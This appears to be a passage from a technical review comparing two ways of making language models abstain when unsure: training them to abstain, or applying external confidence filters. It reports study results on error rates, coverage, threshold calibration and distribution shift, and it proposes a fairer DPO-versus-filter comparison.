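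If preference training works the same way, a developer could use only the pairs that rank correct answers above wrong ones and leave abstention to a filter. The evidence for this is limited. The filtered, accuracy-trained model's advantage over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, where its error rate was about five points lower. On the other two models it was slightly higher on average. Accuracy training can also make a model's own confidence scores less informative, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B, so the developer should refit the filter after training.

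Other evidence favours training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition maths, each with a different penalty for errors. They compared these with a model trained to state its confidence, whose answers they withheld when its confidence was too low. The two approaches scored about the same when errors carried no penalty, but the separately trained models did better at every penalty above zero, especially high ones. The comparison covers only stated confidence, so a probe or semantic entropy might have done better.

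Those models also lost more correct answers for each error avoided as the penalty rose. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut errors from 11.4% to 6.3% and correct answers only from 88.5% to 87.6%. Raising it from 5 to 10 cut errors from 5.2% to 2.8%, but correct answers fell from 81.8% to 62.9%, a loss of almost eight for each error avoided.

### Can a model adjust to a stated price of error?

Training separate copies for different users would be unnecessary if one model could follow a penalty stated in its prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model this way, but its abstention rate varied by only eight percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained with one fixed penalty equal to the average.

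Prompting without training had less effect. Across 1,273 medical questions, none of 11 widely used models from 2024 and 2025 abstained, even when a wrong answer would lose 100 points. On harder science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with the largest penalty. These models are now old, and the newer ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold.

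A higher threshold can make small open models abstain less often instead of more. When Moon stated the scoring rule without telling the models how to word an abstention, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

Moon then kept the same 12 models but applied the threshold outside them, using calibrated P(True). The table compares this filter with the "I abstain" prompt described earlier.

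| Threshold | Prompt: coverage | Prompt: answered accuracy | Filter: coverage | Filter: answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Unlike the prompted models, the filter responds to the threshold as it should. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter scored clearly higher, mainly because it answered far more questions. At 0.75, Moon found no clear difference between the two, and at 0.9 both scored about the same as always abstaining. The calibration used labelled questions from the test, leaving out each question's own label. This is more help than a developer would normally have.

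### What the threshold depends on

The threshold is easy to change, but it is reliable only if the calibration questions resemble the ones people ask. When Moon calibrated the filter on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure subjects, the filter let through answers to 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the filter withhold too many answers, which did less harm. With Llama 2 in 2024, a threshold chosen for arithmetic likewise withheld almost no answers on GSM8K.

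Calibration doesn't need many labels if they come from suitable questions. In Moon's tests on OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 0.75, the filter scored worse than always abstaining when calibrated on 100 labelled questions, but better with 200. Using all 2,540 improved the score only slightly more.

The best confidence score also varies with the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had Qwen models check their own answers. When the 7-billion-parameter model answered only the 80% of school science questions it was most confident about, its error rate was 27.1% if confidence came from the self-check and 36.9% if it came from the average probability of the answer's words. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the self-check gave 39.5% and the average probability gave 44.4%, but adding up the words' log-probabilities gave 37.5%. A model that has learned a misconception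 will tend to approve it when asked to check.

A separate check may also need more than one score. A question with a false premise has no right answer, but a model can still answer it confidently. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that measures of confidence in the output were poor at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, while the model's internal activations separated them almost perfectly. The researchers set limits on both wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a single confidence threshold that met both limits kept 31% of the correct answers, while separate thresholds for the two problems kept 75%.

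Training can also improve the score itself. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training a model's stated confidence by comparing it across many questions and rewarding the model for confidence values that let more answers through at a chosen level of risk. This requires changing the model, but it keeps the filter's main advantage, which is that the developer can set the threshold afterwards.

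### What training still offers

A trained model can answer or say "I don't know" in one pass, with no extra component to maintain. How much computation this saves depends on the filter. P(True) needs a second call to the model, and Zhang and colleagues' version of semantic entropy needs ten more answers to every question. A probe adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide. Most filters also have to wait for a complete answer, so a model may reason at length only for the filter to reject the result.

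Another advantage of training the model to abstain is that anyone who downloads it gets this behavior without having to install a separate filter.

*Rejection Improves Reliability* adds that someone has to write the replies a filter shows, whereas a trained model can abstain in its own words. This matters when the wording tells the person what is missing. Recipes that use one fixed abstention sentence lose this advantage, because a filter could show the same sentence.

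Developers can also combine the two. Zhang and colleagues put a probe on the answers of a Qwen3-8B model trained with TruthRL. At low coverage on two of the three datasets, this combination sometimes did better than a filter on the accuracy-trained model. But the probe could only make the model more cautious, because there was no answer to show when the model had already abstained.

### A fair comparison with preference-trained models

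None of these studies compares a model trained with DPO on abstention pairs against a strong filter at equal coverage. *Rejection Improves Reliability* comes closest, but it used a reward model rather than DPO, its filters used far fewer labels than its model training did, and coverage differed between methods.

A fair test would start both methods from the same model and use the same labelled questions. The filter should use a probe or semantic entropy as well as P(True), with its threshold set so that the filtered model answers as many questions as the DPO model. Training several DPO models on different mixes of pairs would let the developer compare the methods at more than one level of coverage.

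The test would also need a DPO model trained only on pairs that rank correct answers above wrong ones, with a filter added afterwards. If that model did as well as one trained on the full set of pairs, the abstention pairs would have added nothing a filter couldn't. Testing on questions unlike the training data matters just as much, because both filters and trained models have done badly on such questions, and no one has measured whose performance drops more.
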